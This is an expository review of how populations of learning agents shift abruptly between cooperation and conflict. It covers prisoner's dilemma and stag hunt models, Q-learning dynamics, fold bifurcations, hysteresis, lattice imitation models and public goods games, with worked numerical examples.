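# Predicting abrupt shifts between cooperation and conflict in populations of learning agents

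## What is an abrupt shift between cooperation and conflict, and what would it mean to predict one?

When agents interact repeatedly and each one learns from its own rewards, the group often settles into a pattern. The agents may share a resource and leave one another alone, or they may cheat and fight. The pattern depends on conditions such as how much an agent can gain by cheating, how fast a shared resource grows back and how many agents there are. In some models, a small change in these conditions moves the whole population from cooperation to conflict or back again. Researchers call such a shift a phase transition, a critical transition, a regime shift or a tipping point, depending on their discipline.

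### Two games

Most of the research starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A social dilemma is a situation with this same structure, among two agents or thousands, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

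The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, R is larger than T, so nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but cooperating with a defector is still the worst outcome. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, explain that both greed and fear motivate players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear does in the stag hunt. They count both games as social dilemmas, although the stag hunt doesn't meet the stricter definition above.

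Their example payoffs show why the difference matters for abrupt shifts. Suppose a player's partner cooperates with probability p. In their prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 3p + 1, so defecting always earns one point more. In their stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), cooperating earns 4p and defecting earns 2p + 1, which are equal when p is one half. Cooperation therefore spreads if more than half of the population cooperates and dies out if fewer than half do. This gives the stag hunt two stable states, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, while the plain prisoner's dilemma has only the second. Many models of abrupt shifts add something to the prisoner's dilemma, such as reputations or a resource that can collapse, that makes a cooperative state stable too.

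### How the agents learn

In older models of evolving populations, agents copy neighbours who earn more. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns by trial and error from the consequences of its own actions. The algorithm that comes up most often is Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation it can tell apart. The number, called a Q-value, is an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking that action. After each action the agent revises the estimate for that action:

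new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much future reward counts. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. With those settings, if the old estimate is 20, the reward is 3 and the best next estimate is also 20, the bracket comes to 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. The estimate then moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 21, to 20.1.

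The agent also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. Zhao and colleagues let their agents take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one on 1 percent of steps. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice, is smoother. With two actions, the formula is

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp((Q_D − Q_C) / τ))

where Q_C and Q_D are the estimates for cooperating and defecting, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose defection is one point ahead. At τ = 1 the agent still cooperates 27 percent of the time. At τ = 10 it cooperates 48 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss, and at τ = 0.1 it does so about once in 22,000 choices. The exploration rate is the general term for how often or how strongly an agent tries actions other than the one it rates best, and both the random 1 percent and the temperature are ways of setting it.

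A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment is mathematically guaranteed to converge. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) explain in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that this guarantee fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment contains other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. When one agent drifts towards defection, the others earn less by cooperating, and they adjust in turn. This feedback can keep a population's behaviour stable or change it substantially.

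### What counts as conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with only partly overlapping goals that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This includes both overfishing a lake and going to war. Experimenters have to measure something narrower, and their measures differ.

Zhao and colleagues measure conflict by defection. They place 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours, and record the share that cooperate. Leibo and colleagues measure conflict by attacks in a game called Gathering, where two agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival off the map for a fixed time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.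 After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly or rivals stayed off the map for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how often war broke out among agents built on commercial language models. In each of up to ten periods, the agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. They worked from a description of the game and a record of their own earlier choices and reasoning, rather than learning from reward as Q-learners do. War broke out in 65 percent of two-agent games. The rate was 81.3 percent with three agents, 100 percent when the agents knew which period was the last, and 42.5 percent when they could send each other messages.

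The choice of measure affects how large a change appears. A game counts as a war if anyone attacks, so adding a third agent produces more wars even if no agent becomes more aggressive. If agents chose independently, a war rate of 65 percent with two agents would mean that each attacked in about 41 percent of games, and three such agents would produce a war in 79 percent. Most of the rise that Chupilkin found could come from this arithmetic. A jump in the number of wars is therefore weak evidence that the agents' own behaviour changed abruptly.

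### The vocabulary of jumps

A forecaster would want to predict jumps in the cooperation level, which is the share of cooperative actions or agents in a population. A control parameter is a condition that someone varies from outside, such as the temptation to defect or the regrowth time of apples. A stable state is one that the population returns to after a small disturbance. A threshold is a value of the control parameter at which the population's long-run behaviour changes in kind, for instance because a stable state appears or disappears.

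Crossing a threshold need not produce a jump. In a continuous transition, the cooperation level has a kink at the threshold but no gap. For example, it might stay at zero up to the threshold and rise steadily from there. In a discontinuous transition, the level jumps from one value to another.

A diagram of the discontinuous case has the control parameter on the horizontal axis, with conditions more favourable to cooperation to the right, and the cooperation level on the vertical axis. A low solid line marks the stable state of defection and runs from the left edge to somewhat past the middle. A high solid line marks the stable state of cooperation and runs from somewhat before the middle to the right edge. Where the two lines overlap, the population is bistable, meaning that both states are stable under the same conditions and the starting point determines which one it reaches. A dashed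 curve joins the right-hand end of the low line to the left-hand end of the high line and marks an unstable state. A population that starts just above this curve moves up to cooperation, and one that starts just below it moves down to defection.

At each point where the dashed curve meets a solid line, a stable state and an unstable one merge and disappear. This is called a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = r + x², where x is the state of the system and r is the control parameter. When r is negative, the system has two resting points, a stable one at −√(−r) and an unstable one at +√(−r). They approach each other as r rises, merge at r = 0, and disappear when r is positive. With no resting point nearby, x then keeps increasing.

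The same diagram shows hysteresis. As a defecting population moves slowly to the right, it stays on the low line until that line ends, then jumps to the high one. If it then moves back to the left, it stays on the high line well past the point where it jumped up. It shifts back at a different parameter value, or in some systems never, so restoring the old conditions may not restore the old behaviour.

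*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with this layout. Two learning agents share an environment that can collapse if they defect, and the control parameter is the discount factor. Every starting point leads to full defection when the discount factor is below about 0.7, and to full cooperation when it is above about 0.85. In between, both outcomes are stable.

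### Three kinds of abruptness

Researchers use the word "abrupt" for at least three different observations, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

One kind of abrupt shift is a gap across runs, where the experimenter runs the population afresh at many parameter values and finds that the cooperation level differs sharply between neighbouring values. Zhao and colleagues did this by raising the temptation to defect, b. Their populations could reach full cooperation for b up to 0.42, and beyond that range the outcome switched abruptly to full defection. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80 percent, depending on the random start. This is good evidence of bistability but weaker evidence of hysteresis, which one would test by moving b up and then back down within the same run. Averages can also hide a gap. Barfuss and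 colleagues started their agents from 250 random positions at each discount factor, and the mean outcome rose smoothly across the bistable range because a growing share of the starts led to cooperation. The mean can rise this way even if hardly any pair of agents ends up near it.

Another is tipping within a run, where conditions drift while the agents are learning and the population shifts partway through. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on climate, separates three causes. Drifting conditions can carry the system past the point where its stable state vanishes or becomes unstable. Random fluctuations can push the system out of a state that is still stable. Or conditions can change so quickly that the system falls too far behind a moving stable state to return to it, even though that state never vanished. Drift in a real system usually mixes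 these causes, and according to *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015), there is no universally agreed rigorous definition of a tipping point. The speed of change deserves particular attention when agents learn, because an agent with a low learning rate is slow to respond when its rewards change.

The last is a late shift in training under constant conditions. Goll and colleagues let two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with softmax choice. In one run, the agents began by cooperating 90 and 70 percent of the time and seemed to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps they abandoned it, and they later fell into a permanent oscillation. Cooperation was never stable in this system, but the agents left it very slowly because a Q-learner updates its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite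 sequence near their threshold, where cooperation collapsed early, stayed close to zero, and recovered after roughly 100,000 steps. Anyone who had stopped those runs halfway would probably have recorded defection. A late shift can therefore distort a search for gaps across runs, since the apparent threshold depends on how long the experimenter waits.

### Three things to predict

"Predicting a shift" can also mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

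The most modest forecast is that, somewhere in the range of conditions that matter, there is a threshold at which long-run behaviour changes in kind. Even this helps someone decide whether test results from one set of conditions apply to another. The forecast would be wrong if behaviour changed steeply but continuously.

A forecast of location gives a value for the threshold, or two values, one for each direction, where there is hysteresis. It also has to specify what was held constant. Zhao and colleagues fixed the temptation at 0.42 and raised only the learning rate, which took the population from high cooperation to full defection. A threshold measured for one kind of learner may therefore be wrong for another. Inside a bistable range, even exact knowledge of the thresholds gives only a probability for each outcome, unless the forecaster also knows where the population starts.

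Predicting timing is the most demanding task, because the forecaster must watch a running population and say in advance when it will shift. Knowing where the threshold lies helps if conditions drift slowly and at a known speed. It helps much less if chance fluctuations or rapid change can tip the population early. It does not help at all with a shift that comes late in training, because no parameter is moving towards a threshold. Goll and colleagues built equations that reproduce the general timescale of their agents' shifts, but the moment of the shift varied from run to run with the agents' random choices. A timing forecast might still work without knowledge of the threshold if the population's fluctuations change in a recognisable way before the shift.

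### Why phase transitions appear on a list of AI risks

In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They also describe seven factors that make these failures more likely. One factor, which they call destabilising dynamics, is the tendency of agents that adapt to one another to produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour. They list phase transitions under this factor, along with feedback loops and chaos.

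Hammond and colleagues argue that a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents or a shift in the situations the agents face, can abruptly alter how the whole system behaves. Both changes are ordinary once AI agents are in use, and neither requires a fault in any individual agent. A developer who tested each agent alone, or tested the group just short of a threshold, might find nothing wrong. They suggest monitoring such systems and, in safety-critical settings, forcing pauses or a return to earlier strategies when behaviour leaves set bounds.

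Hammond and colleagues cite a mathematical example from *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, in which Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) analysed a smoothed version of Q-learning. They showed that an infinitesimal change in the exploration rate can radically change the number and stability of a game's equilibria, the states at which learning can come to rest. Hammond and colleagues add that the resulting loss in the agents' performance is potentially unbounded. The example shows that learning agents can have thresholds, but it does not show how often thresholds occur among the much more complicated agents that companies deploy. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on destabilising dynamics has mostly dealt with "small, abstract games with simple AI systems and learning algorithms."

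## What thresholds appear when fixed strategies compete on a lattice or network?

In the simplest populations with thresholds, agents do not learn from their own rewards. Each agent always cooperates or always defects until it copies a neighbour, usually one that is doing better. Researchers have studied such models for more than three decades and have located some of the thresholds to several decimal places. In the basic versions, the cooperation level falls continuously to zero, more and more steeply as it nears the threshold. Jumps appear in versions with punishment and in some games played in groups.

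### How clusters keep cooperators alive

Without a grid, imitation drives the share of cooperators towards zero. Szabó and Fáth show this in *Evolutionary games on graphs* with a mean-field approximation, which treats every agent as playing against the population average. Defectors always earn more, so agents copy them more often.

Nowak and May (1992) put agents on a square grid and simplified the prisoner's dilemma so that only the temptation payoff, b, varied. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and all other payoffs are 0. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because a cheated cooperator gets no less than a pair of defectors, but they found the same qualitative behaviour when the cheated cooperator got slightly less. In each round, every agent plays its eight neighbours and itself, as if each cell housed a small family, and adds up its payoffs. Each agent then adopts the strategy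 of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours, with all agents updating simultaneously.

Cooperators can survive because they advance along straight borders with defectors, although they lose ground at some corners. When b = 1.85, a cooperator on a straight border scores 6, from five cooperating neighbours and itself. A defector on the border touches three cooperators and scores 3b, or 5.55, so it copies its higher-scoring neighbour and becomes a cooperator. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and scores 5b, or 9.25. Defectors advance there because a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators scores 9.

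Straight borders favour cooperators when b is below 2 (3b < 6), and corners favour defectors when b is above 1.8 (5b > 9). Between these values, clusters of both kinds keep expanding, colliding and breaking up, and the share of cooperators settles at about the same level from almost any starting arrangement. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model, gives this share as about 0.318 for b = 1.85. Outside this range, the final share depends on the starting arrangement.

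The cooperation level in this model moves in sudden steps. Every score is a whole number or a whole-number multiple of b, so the outcome can change only at values of b where two possible scores tie, such as 9/5 or 2. These steps depend on agents always copying the top scorer, however small its lead. When Szabó and Tőke made imitation noisy in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, the steps became steep but continuous slopes, which sharpened as they reduced the noise.

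Cao and Hwa, in *Phase transition in evolutionary games*, investigated whether the population goes through a phase transition, in the physicist's sense, as b rises from 1.8 to 2. They ran Nowak and May's model a thousand times on a 120 × 120 grid, for 50 rounds each, with half the cells cooperating at the start. They divided the grid into squares between 5 and 20 cells wide and measured how unevenly the cooperators filled them. Near many phase transitions, clusters of all sizes occur, and this unevenness grows in a characteristic way as the squares shrink. Cao and Hwa summarised the pattern with an exponent of 1.23 ± 0.15. A standard theory of phase transitions gives 1.304, which is within that margin of error, and they concluded that the population does go through a phase transition.

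This result is suggestive at best. The margin of error is wide, and Cao and Hwa measured spatial patterns within the range rather than how the cooperation level changes as b rises. Their method therefore gives a range of b rather than a threshold, and it can't be used to distinguish a kink in the cooperation level from a jump.

### Two thresholds on a square lattice

Noisy imitation makes it possible to locate thresholds precisely. At each step of Szabó and Fáth's version, the computer picks a random agent X and a random neighbour Y. X then copies Y's strategy with probability

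1 / (1 + exp((U_X − U_Y) / K))

where U_X and U_Y are the two agents' total payoffs and K is the noise. With K = 0.4, X copies a neighbour who is one point ahead 92 percent of the time, and a neighbour who is one point behind 8 percent of the time. The formula has the same shape as softmax choice, with K in place of the temperature. It governs whom an agent copies, though, and involves no estimates of future reward.

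Szabó and Fáth give two thresholds for a square lattice on which each agent plays its four neighbours but not itself, with K = 0.4. Cooperators take over the whole lattice when the temptation to defect, b, is below 0.9520, and defectors take over when it is above 1.07277. Between these values, both strategies survive, and the mix does not depend on the starting arrangement. The lower threshold lies outside the prisoner's dilemma, which requires b to exceed the reward for mutual cooperation, set at 1. Cooperators would vanish at b = 1 if every agent played against the population average, so clustering lets them withstand only about 7 percent more temptation.

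These numbers hold for one lattice and one noise level. In Szabó and Tőke's model, agents also play themselves, which helps cooperators, and the upper threshold is 1.8472 at K = 0.1 and 1.6644 at K = 0.5. On the lattice without self-play, the upper threshold falls to 1 as K becomes very small or very large, so cooperators do best at an intermediate level of noise. At b = 1.03, they survive only if K is between about 0.08 and 1.15, so varying the noise while holding the temptation constant also produces two thresholds.

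The shape of the lattice affects whether cooperation survives, even when the number of neighbours stays the same. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, compares the square lattice with others, including the kagome lattice, in which triangles meet at their corners and each agent again has four neighbours. According to Szabó and Fáth, cooperation on the kagome lattice survives even as the noise goes to zero. Three cooperators in a triangle each earn 2 from the other two, while a neighbouring defector earns only b. That defector will probably copy them, and if the third member of its own triangle does too, that triangle also becomes stable.

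### Why cooperation fades out without a jump

Just below the upper threshold, the few remaining cooperators live in small, scattered colonies. In Szabó and Tőke's simulations, these colonies drift across the lattice and can merge when they meet. A colony can also split into several parts or disappear. Cooperation persists as long as colonies split often enough to replace those that disappear.

The same process occurs in a simple model of an epidemic, in which infected sites infect their neighbours and recover at a constant rate. Physicists place both models in a family called the directed percolation class. What the members share is a state that the system cannot leave once it gets there. An epidemic cannot restart when nobody is infected, and imitators cannot rediscover cooperation when nobody is left to copy. Models in this class have different thresholds but approach them in the same way.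 In two dimensions, the cooperation level near the threshold follows

cooperation level ∝ (b_c − b)^0.583

where b_c is the threshold. Each time b moves half the remaining distance to the threshold, the level falls by about a third. It reaches zero with no gap, so the transition is continuous. But the slope of the curve grows without limit on the way, and a researcher who tried only a few widely spaced values of b could easily mistake it for a jump. Knowing that the threshold is at 1.07277 does not settle which of the two it is.

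Simulations can make the drop look more abrupt than it is. Near the threshold, the population takes about twenty times longer to settle each time the distance to the threshold shrinks tenfold. Fluctuations also grow relative to the number of cooperators left. In a small population, a chance fluctuation can wipe out the last colonies of cooperators at a value of b where a larger population would have kept them. The recorded level of cooperation then drops straight to zero. Szabó and Hauert warn about such accidental extinctions in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, and use lattices with up to four million sites.

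Approximate calculations can also produce a false jump. For the four-neighbour lattice at K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth compared the simulations with calculations that track every possible arrangement of a small patch of agents. A patch of four gave a sudden drop to zero, while a patch of nine gave a continuous decline ending at b = 1.0661, close to the simulated threshold. Small patches leave out the long-range correlations that dominate near the threshold.

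### When benefit over cost exceeds the number of neighbours

Most of the thresholds so far come from simulation, but one well-known threshold has a formula. It applies to the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c per neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit B. Defectors pay and give nothing. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues studied this game in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, using networks where each agent has k neighbours.

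In the main model, a random agent dies at each step and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with a copy of themselves. Each neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness, which is a constant plus a small multiple of its payoff. Biologists call this weak selection because the game only slightly affects who gets copied.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing for a site left empty by an agent that died. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, including the one that died. Both competitors receive B from each cooperator among their other neighbours. They received the same amount from the agent that died, so that cancels out. The result depends on how many more cooperators the cooperator has among its other neighbours than the defector has.

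Ohtsuki and colleagues answered this with a pair approximation, a calculation that also tracks how often each kind of agent neighbours each other kind. Copies appear next to their parents, so cooperators tend to sit beside cooperators. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has. It therefore receives one extra benefit and pays k costs, and its payoff exceeds the defector's by B − ck. Selection favours cooperation when this is positive:

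B / c > k

With four neighbours and a cost of 1, the cooperator is one point behind at a benefit of 3 and one point ahead at a benefit of 5, so the threshold is 4. Cooperation is easier with fewer neighbours because a cooperator bears the cost of helping fewer recipients.

Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, showed that the threshold falls if agents' behaviour changes the game they play next. In their basic example there are two donation games with the same cost. Two neighbours who both cooperate go on to the more valuable game, with benefit B₁. If either defects, they go on to the less valuable one, with benefit B₂. The condition becomes

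B₁ / c > k − k′, where k′ = ((k − 1) / 2) × (B₁ − B₂) / c

If k = 4 and c = 1 again, and the benefits differ by 0.9, then k′ is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and the threshold drops from 4 to 2.65. With B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 2.1, selection would oppose cooperation in either game alone, but it favours cooperation when agents move between them because mutual cooperation now brings a delayed bonus. Su and colleagues calculated that the population evolves as if each pair of cooperators received an extra payoff, which is 0.54 per agent in this example.

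The effect is larger in dense networks. With 100 neighbours, a difference of 1 between the benefits cuts the threshold from 100 to 50.5. If mutual cooperation instead led to the worse game and one-sided defection to the better one, the threshold would rise to 150.5. The effect is weaker if only the games around the empty site change, rather than all games at once. Su and colleagues' formula for that case gives a threshold of about 2.86 in the four-neighbour example.

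### What the rule leaves out

Ohtsuki and colleagues say that selection favours cooperation when the strategy of a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a greater than 1/N chance of eventually taking over, where 1/N is the probability if the game had no effect. This is a weaker condition than the phrase suggests. In a population of 500, passing the threshold moves the probability from slightly below 0.2 percent to slightly above. Nearly every run still ends in defection, and an observer who compared a few dozen runs from either side of the threshold would see no difference.

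The same threshold does look like a jump in the equations for an infinite population. The payoff gap B − ck does not depend on the number of cooperators, so the equations lead to full defection below the threshold and full cooperation above it, with no range in which both are stable. The rule can therefore describe a jump or an imperceptible change, depending on population size and the strength of selection.

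The rule also depends on how agents update. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the threshold rises to k + 2 if a random agent compares itself with its neighbours and may keep its own strategy. If agents reproduce first and their offspring then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation in an ordinary donation game, however large the benefit. The derivation assumes the population is much larger than k and every agent has the same number of neighbours. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, a benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary for cooperation but not always sufficient. The rule was less accurate on networks where some agents had many more neighbours than others.

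Weak selection is the assumption that matters most for predicting shifts. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show this with simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice with a temptation of 1.7. Under very weak selection, the population changed almost at random and soon became all cooperators or all defectors. When selection was ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a lasting, fluctuating mix. Exact mathematics for weak selection now exists for any network, but the computation it requires grows quickly with population size, and the largest population analyzed this way in the literature has about 5,000 agents. For stronger selection, according to Wang and colleagues, exact analysis is feasible only on special networks such as stars.

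This explains why the formula B / c > k can't give a threshold like 1.07277. Szabó and Fáth's agents compare themselves with one random neighbour, and under weak selection this update rule never favours cooperation in an ordinary donation game. Weak selection in their model means very large K, where the upper threshold indeed falls to 1. The coexistence they found at K = 0.4 depends on agents responding fairly strongly to payoffs, and researchers still rely on simulation to study selection that strong.

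### Public goods games with and without jumps

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each cooperator puts one unit into a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor r, and everyone in the group receives an equal share. In a group of five, a contributor gets back r/5 of the unit it put in, so contributing lowers its own payoff whenever r is below 5.

Szabó and Hauert simulated this game on a square lattice with noisy imitation. As r fell, the share of cooperators declined continuously to zero at r = 4.526, as directed percolation predicts. A pair approximation put the threshold at 2.694, so it can be far off when selection isn't weak. They then added loners, who take a small fixed income instead of playing. Cooperators now persisted at values of r close to 2, because loners replace defectors where defectors are common, and cooperators can then replace loners.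 As r rose, the loners disappeared at r = 4.6005, again continuously, so adding a strategy does not by itself produce a jump. Hauert (2005) wrote in *Public goods games* that nobody had yet found a discontinuous transition in spatial games of this kind.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) describes a lattice with defectors, ordinary cooperators and punishers, who also pay into a fund that fines others. When the fine passes a critical value, punishers abruptly replace ordinary cooperators as the strategy that coexists with defectors. In one case the critical fine was 2.0. The fund ended up unsustainable at a fine of 1.99 and sustainable at 2.01, but the two runs were equivalent for a substantial time before they diverged, so an observer could not have told them apart by the fund's balance during that period.

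A single model can have both discontinuous and continuous transitions. In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013), some agents always punish defectors and others do so conditionally. With r = 3.5 and a punishment cost of 0.3, raising the fine first causes conditional punishers to abruptly replace ordinary cooperators. At a higher fine, unconditional punishers abruptly replace the conditional ones. At a still higher fine, the share of defectors falls continuously to zero. The two abrupt transitions change which strategy survives alongside defectors. Because punishers also contribute to the pool, total contributions may change less abruptly than the mix of strategies.

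The cause of these jumps is less clear than their existence. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, suggests that in a model with a punishment fund, competing groups of strategies form and break up on different time scales. Spatial structure is not essential, because the jumps also occur in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012), where anyone in the population can meet anyone else.

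Jumps can also occur without punishment if payoffs don't rise in proportion to the number of cooperators. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) examines populations that play both two-player and three-player games. If each extra cooperator adds more to the payoff than the last in one kind of game and less than the last in the other, a state in which cooperators and defectors coexist can end at a fold, where the population jumps to full cooperation. Changing only the proportion of three-player games can turn a continuous transition into a discontinuous one. Game transitions can have a similar effect when agents interact in groups. In *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Chen, Wu and Guan (2025) found bistability in both their equations and simulations, with full defection as one stable outcome and either full cooperation or coexistence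 as the other.

Direct tests for hysteresis provide better evidence of a jump than a steep curve does. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) reports such a test for a game in which each additional cooperator adds more than the last. When the groups overlapped at random, cooperation followed clearly different paths as r was raised and then lowered. Final outcomes clustered at low and high levels of cooperation, with little in between. The gap between the paths did not shrink when the population grew from 500 to 800 agents, although that range is narrow for drawing conclusions about large populations. When the members of each group also interacted in all the smaller groups they could form, the two paths moved much closer together, and outcomes spread over many intermediate levels. Some memory of past conditions remained,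 so this was neither a clean jump nor an ordinary continuous transition.

The Q-learners that Zhao and colleagues studied had none of these additions, yet their cooperation collapsed abruptly on the same kind of lattice where cooperation among imitators fades out continuously. The payoffs were not identical to those in the imitation models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the way the agents learned made the collapse abrupt.

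## How can learning turn a small change in conditions into a jump?

A learning population jumps to another state when a gradual change in conditions removes the one it had settled into. Researchers have proved that this happens in some two-agent games, and have traced it in equations for agents whose environment can collapse. The point at which the jump happens depends on both the payoffs and the exploration rate. More exploration can destroy cooperation or rescue it, depending on the game.

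### Q-learning without the noise

An ordinary Q-learner reacts to every lucky or unlucky reward, which makes its path hard to analyse. Leonardos and Piliouras studied a smooth version, in which each agent plays many rounds before it adjusts its behaviour, so that luck averages out. The probability x_i of choosing action i changes according to

(dx_i/dt) / x_i = β(u_i − ū) − α(ln x_i − Σ x_j ln x_j)

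Here u_i is the payoff from action i given what the other agents are doing, and ū is the agent's average payoff. The setting β controls how strongly the agent responds to payoffs, and α controls how fast it forgets old ones. The first term moves the agent towards actions with above-average payoffs, and the second moves it towards an even mix of actions. The ratio δ = α/β is the exploration rate, which plays the same role as the temperature in softmax choice.

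With only two actions and a cooperating share x, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [β(u_C − u_D) − α ln(x/(1 − x))]

The logarithm is zero when half the population cooperates, positive above that and negative below it. Exploration therefore always pushes the population towards one half. The population rests where this push balances the payoffs:

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (u_C − u_D) / δ

Economists call such a resting point a quantal response equilibrium. Every agent makes softmax choices in response to its payoffs, and the agents' choices together produce those same payoffs. As δ falls to zero, these points approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own action. As δ becomes very large, every agent chooses each action with nearly equal probability.

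Exploration and learning produce a jump only if the advantage of cooperating grows as more agents cooperate and changes sign along the way. The prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 doesn't meet this condition. Defecting earns one point more whatever the others do, so the right-hand side is always −1/δ. There is therefore only one resting point, and it moves smoothly as δ changes.

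The smooth equation also can't reproduce the late collapse of cooperation that Goll and colleagues observed, because it models agents as learning about both actions at the same rate, whichever one they take.

### A stag hunt worked out in full

Take a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, and add a bonus s for cooperating, which may be negative. Cooperating earns 4x + s on average, and defecting earns 3x + 2(1 − x), or x + 2. The resting points satisfy

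ln(x/(1 − x)) = (3x − 2 + s) / δ

Without a bonus or exploration, cooperation spreads if more than two thirds of the population cooperates; otherwise, it dies out. The table shows how the resting points change as exploration increases, with s = 0.

| Exploration rate δ | Defecting state | Unstable state | Cooperative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
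| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.33 | 0.002 | none | none |

The cooperative and unstable states meet in a fold at δ ≈ 0.321, where cooperation is about 0.88 in both. With slightly more exploration, cooperation falls to 0.002, because a few more exploratory defections make cooperating less worthwhile for everyone else, who then defect more often. Beyond the fold, this feedback continues until almost no cooperation is left.

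Lowering the exploration rate δ again doesn't restore cooperation, because the defecting state exists at every value of δ. The population stays in that state and cooperates even less. Raising δ further increases cooperation, but only towards one half, and the population returns to defection when δ falls.

The bonus is a second control parameter. A resting point is stable if a small rise in x increases the push of exploration more than it increases the payoff advantage. At a fold, these two effects are equal, which for this game means x(1 − x) = δ/3. When δ = 0.3, the folds are at x = 0.887 and x = 0.113, and substituting these values into the resting-point equation gives the two thresholds for s.

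When s drops below about −0.04, the cooperation level falls from 0.89 to 0.001. Cooperation returns only when s rises above about 1.04, where the level jumps from 0.11 to 0.999. A fee worth about 1 percent of the reward for mutual cooperation is enough to end cooperation here, and the bonus that restores it is about 24 times as large. The bonus can be temporary, because once cooperation has returned, the level stays at 0.94 after s goes back to zero.

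The same jump can be pictured on a landscape. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that in a class of games that includes every two-player, two-action coordination game, smooth Q-learning always climbs a surface until it comes to rest. The surface's height is a measure of the payoffs plus δ times the entropy, which is largest when agents choose evenly. In the stag hunt without exploration, the peak at full defection is 0.67 above the valley at two-thirds cooperation, while the peak at full cooperation is only 0.17 above it. Exploration raises the middle of the surface, and the lower, cooperative peak disappears first. The population then climbs to the peak on the defection side.

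### How much exploration can help or harm

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that for any number M, however large, there is a game in which agents who explore for a while and then stop end up with M times less than agents who never explored much, and another game in which they end up with M times more. This is still true if only one agent explores.

Consider a variant of the stag hunt with R = 100, T = 99.5, P = 1 and S = 0. The advantage of cooperating is 1.5x − 1, half of what it was before, so the fold occurs at half the previous exploration rate, about 0.16. A brief rise past that point takes agents from 100 points a round to 1. The loss can be this large because learners respond to differences between the payoffs of their own actions, which can be tiny even when the two outcomes pay very different amounts.

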